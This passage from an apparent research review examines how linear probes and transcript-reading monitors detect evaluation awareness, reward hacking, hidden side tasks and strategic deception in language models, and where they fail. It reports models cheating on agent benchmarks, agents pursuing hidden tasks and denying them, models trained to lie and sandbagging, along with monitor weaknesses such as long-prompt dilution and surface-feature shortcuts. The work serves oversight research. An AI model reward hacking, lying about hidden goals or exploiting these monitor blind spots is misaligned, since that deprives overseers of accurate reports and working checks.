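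Almost any direction that reflects format will therefore get a fairly good score. To measure this, Noël adapted the control task, randomly choosing which prompt in each of Manek's pairs counted as the test and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The resulting directions were meaningless, but they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four models.

Heidari and colleagues had also tried random directions and found an average AUROC of about 0.5. But a random direction is as likely to rank tests above real use as below it, so the average is close to 0.5 even if every direction separates the prompts to some extent. A control has to go through the same steps as the score it checks, including choosing the best layer and the sign.

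A score from a single wording isn't good evidence that a model represents being tested, but as Noël also says, these results don't rule out that models can.

### Testing a probe across formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with four sets of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B:

- exam questions in their usual format, for example multiple-choice;
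- requests from real users in free text;
- real requests that a language model had rewritten as exam questions;
- opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which stand for tests in free text.

The standard probe was trained on only the first two sets, where format and purpose always go together, and a second probe was trained on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

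| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly detects the exam format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formal language doesn't explain it either, since rewriting the real requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

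At first, the rewriting hid part of the effect. Some rewritten questions included an answer that the language model had filled in, and the standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as tests. After Devbunova removed these answers, the share rose to about 94%.

Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to detect the purpose of a prompt seems too strong. The probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sets, so it could have learned to recognise each set, for instance by the style of the dialogue benchmark. When Devbunova applied it to 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, which are also tests, it classified every one as real use. A probe that detects testing should have recognised at least some of them as tests.

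### Reading a different token

The result can also depend on which token's representation the researcher uses. In Nemotron 49B, the largest model that Heidari and colleagues studied, the last token separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the first few layers and hardly at all in later ones. When they averaged the scores of all tokens instead, the later layers did separate the two, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means the probe tended to rank the prompts the wrong way round. The researchers had set its decision rule on two other benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of truthful answers, and the rule's direction did not hold for MASK.

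Manek built a direction from answer tokens, applied it to prompt tokens, and warns that the sign of the resulting score has no simple meaning. Many probe studies report only how well two groups separate, which hides whether the sign is reversed. A reversed sign is as bad as a failed probe for a monitor that has to raise an alarm at the right moment.

### When each label comes from its own dataset

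In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues gave Qwen3 14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, chosen to represent deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on the model's representations identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from one dataset, so a probe that recognised the datasets would get the same score.

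They then used linear regression to subtract everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format.

This step can't support that conclusion. Each type of reasoning has its own dataset, so the subtraction makes the average representation nearly the same for all three types. As the proof behind LEACE shows, a linear probe then has almost nothing left to learn from, even if the model represents the three types differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real information, but their data can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require several datasets for each type of reasoning, or several types within one dataset.

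One of their baselines also looks wrong. They report that the number of answer options alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy. Abduction questions have two options and all the others have four, so a properly fitted classifier should identify every abduction question and get half of the others right, for a total accuracy of 67%.

### Beating a classifier that sees only the surface

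The same problem arises when researchers look for leaked benchmark items. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, which makes its score a weaker measure of its ability. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish possibly leaked items from items that the model can't have seen. But the probe may succeed just because the two sets of texts differ in other ways.

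Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore compares the probe with a strong classifier that has no access to the model being probed. This surface-only baseline uses word embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probability that a different language model assigns to the text. It was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, whose seen items are older Wikipedia texts and whose unseen items are newer ones, so the two groups differ in topic. On two better-matched pairs of sets, the baseline did no better than guessing. Braun refuses to use WikiMIA to draw any conclusion about leaks, whatever a probe scores on it.

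The representation should also come from before the answer. A model that can answer the question correctly processes the answer differently from one that can't, so a probe on a later representation might detect that the model can answer the question, which doesn't show why it can.

Testing whether a probe is more accurate than its baseline is unreliable when the baseline is poor, as Braun shows with simulated data. Although nothing had leaked, the test raised a false alarm in 3% of cases when the baseline used 96 features and in 99% when it used 1,200. With 1,200 features and few examples, the baseline fitted its training data badly and became less accurate, which made it easier to beat.

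Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = Σ wₗ (probe accuracy at layer l − placebo accuracy at layer l), where the weights wₗ add up to 0

Subtracting the same baseline from every layer would make no difference, because the weights add up to 0. The placebo is a probe's accuracy on two groups of unseen items that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do.

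The method found no leaks, even in a model whose makers had deliberately put benchmark questions into its training data 7 or 50 times. One of four tests on such questions looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but not after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the placebo (p = 0.0745). Either the model has no linear signal of familiarity, or the test is too weak to detect one.

### Building probe data

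Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a model is being tested, and collects 500 test prompts and 500 real requests. Of the test prompts, 450 are multiple-choice and 50 are free text. Of the real requests, 50 are multiple-choice and 450 are free text. A rule that labels every multiple-choice prompt a test and every free-text prompt a real request is right for 900 prompts and wrong for the other 100, which are the conflict examples. Two probes each get 920 prompts right.

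| | 900 ordinary prompts | 100 conflict examples | Accuracy on these data | Accuracy if half were conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format rule | 900 right | 0 right | 90% | 50% |
| Probe A | 890 right | 30 right | 92% | 64% |
| Probe B | 828 right | 92 right | 92% | 92% |

Both probes beat the format rule by two points, but A mostly follows the format and B doesn't depend on it. Reporting accuracy on the conflict examples separately is enough to show this. To keep a probe from learning the format, the researcher has to change the training data, as with the new last layer for the bird classifiers.

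1. **Write matched versions.** Take 50 tasks from each of six sources and write every task in four versions: as a test and as real use, each in multiple-choice format and in free text. This gives 1,200 prompts, and the format rule is right for exactly 600 of them.
2. **Hold out whole sources.** Train on the 800 prompts from four sources and test on the 400 from the other two. All four versions of a task then stay on the same side, and the probe can't succeed by recognising a source.
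3. **Hold out wordings and formats.** Describe tests and real use in at least nine ways each for training, and in different ways for the test prompts. Also test on a format that the training data lack, such as programming tasks.
4. **Train a surface-only baseline.** Fit a classifier to word counts and length on the same 800 prompts and score it on the same 400. If it gets 300 right and the probe gets 312, the difference could easily be chance.
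5. **Add cases where the question doesn't apply.** Include texts that mention tests but don't test the model, such as a news report about a school exam, and label them "not applicable".

The words of a test prompt have to indicate somehow that it is a test, so a classifier that only counts words will do well on wordings it has already seen. On new wordings that share few words with the old ones, its accuracy should fall to about 50%, while the accuracy of a probe that has found something more general should stay above that.

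The news report serves the same purpose as the diagrams without a node A. A probe that reacts to words like "exam" would classify the report as a test, just as the colour probe output "red" regardless of which node was red.

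## Probes that watch for reward hacking and deception

Some researchers use probes to flag problems while a model is running, rather than to find out what it has learned. Such a probe has to predict reliably on new data, including data unlike its training data.

One behaviour these probes are meant to detect is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Developers train language models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line, and reward them when an automatic check finds the task completed. A model asked to repair a program might instead copy the answer key or exploit a bug in the check. It gets the reward anyway, so training makes the cheating more likely.

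### A direction for cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for agents. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a remembered solution word for word, but also recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests. The rates might be lower if the definition required the model to act on such reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in probes that work.

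To detect reward hacking, the researchers computed a direction in the models' representations from simple artificial examples of code, using the difference between two averages, as in the mass-mean truth probes. They then searched internet text for passages that scored highest along this direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to reflect something more general than a pattern in the examples.

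These passages describe cheating but aren't examples of it, so the probe might also flag honest runs that mention cheating. Similarly, a probe meant to detect when a model is being tested might flag a news report about an exam.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data. It also reports that they catch cases that another language model misses when it reads the monitored model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Developers could use these probes to pause a run or to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested several model families on one benchmark and found that signs of reward hacking often appeared in the representations before they appeared in the final output, so probes may also detect it early.

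A probe is worth having only if it beats simpler checks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, trained a very small model on arithmetic problems and planted a bug in the program that assigned the reward. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for certain strings. The model had learned only obvious tricks. Probes should be more useful for cheating that leaves no clear trace in the text.

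### Probes and monitors that read the transcript

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with language models that read an agent's transcript. They trained the probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In most of the false examples, the last answer contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model the probe is for.

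They tested the probes on agents with an ordinary task. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to pursue a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers did the following:

1. Add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
2. Fill in the answer "No" and record the probe's score for it.
3. Replace the answer with "Yes" and record that score.
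4. Subtract the second score from the first, and raise an alarm if the difference is above a threshold.

Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the rest of the transcript adds to both. If the agent has been working on the hidden task, "No" is a lie, and the difference should be large.

On a set of 14 scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the transcript. The difference is much larger when the false alarm rate is low. At a rate of 1%, one of the probes flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

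The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The researchers hid the agent's reasoning from the monitors because they expect that future models' reasoning may not be readable. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best open ones because the companies' services blocked many requests. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same steps they tested it on, so they chose the 1% rate, and it doesn't predict the rate on new data. On a second set of scenarios, with longer runs, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect couldn't choose the question so well.

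In a further experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models can deny the same goal in the same words when only one of them has it, so a reader who can't see their reasoning can't tell which one is lying. The probes' AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models. However, the models' own probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question distinguished lies from true denials about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes.

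### Apollo's deception probes

An earlier and simpler probe comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained it on pairs of prompts for Llama 3.3 70B. One prompt tells the model that it is an honest assistant and the other that it is a deceptive one. In both, the model's answer is the same true statement with the last five words missing. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused the design on a smaller model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, and give the example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The answers are identical, so the probe has to detect what the instruction changed in the representation.

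The probe scores a response by averaging its scores across the response's tokens. Apollo's team set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests, and reported that it then caught 96% of deceptive responses in a set of role-played scenarios. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold so that 1% of all tokens, rather than 1% of responses, exceeded it. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2%.

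Suppose, for example, that 95 honest responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and another 5 honest responses have only 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.6. A threshold just above 0.1 would flag only 25 of the 9,525 tokens, or about 0.3%, but it would raise a false alarm for 5% of the responses.

Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie, but 0.52 for the models trained to lie, even though each of those models had its own newly trained probe.

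The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. For any detector with an AUROC of A, the best threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least

1 − √((1 − A) / 2)

which is 0.65 for A = 0.75. So a good part of the drop probably comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary requests, and not from the probes' ability to rank lies above honest answers.

A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models, seven of them from Cooney's study, and their better results suggest that more varied training data and larger probes help. However, the two teams selected their examples differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

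### Gemini probes on short and long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since used the findings to add probes to its public Gemini models.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, but some users submit entire codebases. To test the probes on inputs this long, they added code to ordinary and harmful requests until the ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

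| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 1.12% | 9.51% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
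| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens the average is 3, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

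Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long prompt gives harmless tokens far more chances to score highly. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens raises a false alarm 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to trigger it. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute.

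The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks in conversations that became harmful over several messages, and it raised false alarms for 11% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of these attacks (14%) but raised more false alarms (20%).

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because it reuses representations that the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues therefore also combined the two, using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

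### Rare events and false alarms

A false alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common attacks are. If r is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the probe catches, and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The selected Gemini probe has d = 0.9142 and f = 0.007 on short prompts. The table applies these rates to a million prompts, with three invented values of r.

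| Attacks among the prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 457,100 | 3,500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,142 | 6,930 | 57% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

The probe is equally good in every row. In the last row, someone checking every alarm would go through about 78 alarms to find one attack. Kramár and colleagues expect attacks to be very rare, so they set the thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

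Goodfire's benchmarks resemble the first row because the models cheated in at least half of the runs. False alarms are a small problem there, but the same probe would be less useful on a model that rarely cheats.

False alarms are a worse problem with agents because a monitor scores every step. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, an honest run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of raising at least one alarm. Errors within a run are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be an obstacle to real use.

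A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews all the alarms in the last row of the table. If its errors are independent of the probe's and occur at their usual rates (0.3% false alarms and 8.58% misses), 84 attacks and 21 false alarms remain, so 80% of the remaining alarms are real. But the prompts that mislead the probe may also be hard for Flash, which has a 14% false alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. At that rate, 986 false alarms remain and only 8% of the remaining alarms are real.

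### Whether a detector needs evidence of use

People who build detectors often don't test whether the model uses the property their probe finds, and there is a reasonable case that they needn't. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack is a fact about the prompt, so a probe that predicts it well is useful whatever the model does with the information. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that lie detectors can be useful as one of several tools for checking a model, even if they detect only something correlated with lying.

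Requiring evidence that the model uses a probe's direction could lead to a worse detector. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions from logistic regression with directions from differences of averages in Llama 3.1 8B, using each to detect a behaviour and to cause it. For deception, logistic regression was better at detecting and the difference of averages was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the results were reversed.

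Relying on prediction alone is risky because a correlate can stop working when conditions change. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found an apparent example in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a linear probe on Apollo's role-played scenarios, again with Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on three other kinds of deception.

| Test data | AUROC of the role-play probe | AUROC with selected directions |
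|---|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | |
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.929 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.606 | 0.832 |

Probes trained on the test domains reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the representations did contain the information. For the last column, Yoo and Skapars still trained the probe on role-play but limited it to about 14 directions, which they chose using labelled examples from the test domain. The directions that the original probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios. As with other shortcuts, held-out examples from the same source couldn't have revealed the problem.

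It isn't clear that testing whether the model uses the feature would have revealed it either. Yoo and Skapars didn't intervene on the model, and a model may well use features of role-play when it plays a role. An intervention shows what a model uses on the inputs tested, and what it uses can also change with the conditions. Some failures have nothing to do with correlates. The linear Gemini probe missed attacks in long prompts because of how it averages, and a test of what the model uses on short prompts wouldn't have shown this. A probe can also keep predicting well when the model doesn't use the feature it detects, as Ghosh found with models that answered as a scholar of the year 1500.

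Labelled examples from the conditions in which developers will use the detector matter more, because they let developers measure how well it predicts there. Security experts can label requests for cyberattacks, and programmers can often check whether code solves a task or just passes the tests.

Clear examples of strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, are scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that most existing examples have other explanations. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. A trained habit can also look like a plan. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, which may want to mislead its owner or may only have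 learned that whining opens the door. Good results on such examples therefore don't show that a probe would detect strategic deception. Evidence that the model uses the signal the probe reads would give some further reason to expect that it would, but if researchers altered that signal and the model's behaviour changed, they would still have to establish that the behaviour was deception.

Some conclusions depend more than others on evidence that the model uses the signal a probe finds. Goodfire's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking is one, because it goes beyond detection. Anyone who hopes to prevent cheating by suppressing the signal also needs to know whether it affects the model's decision to cheat.

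The same applies to what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope", that a lie detector could help show, for example, that a model almost certainly has no hidden goal. If a probe raises an alarm, someone can investigate it, and a false alarm only wastes time. But the claim that a model has no hidden goal would rest on the probe raising no alarm, and a probe that detects only a correlate of lying will also raise none when the model lies without that correlate.
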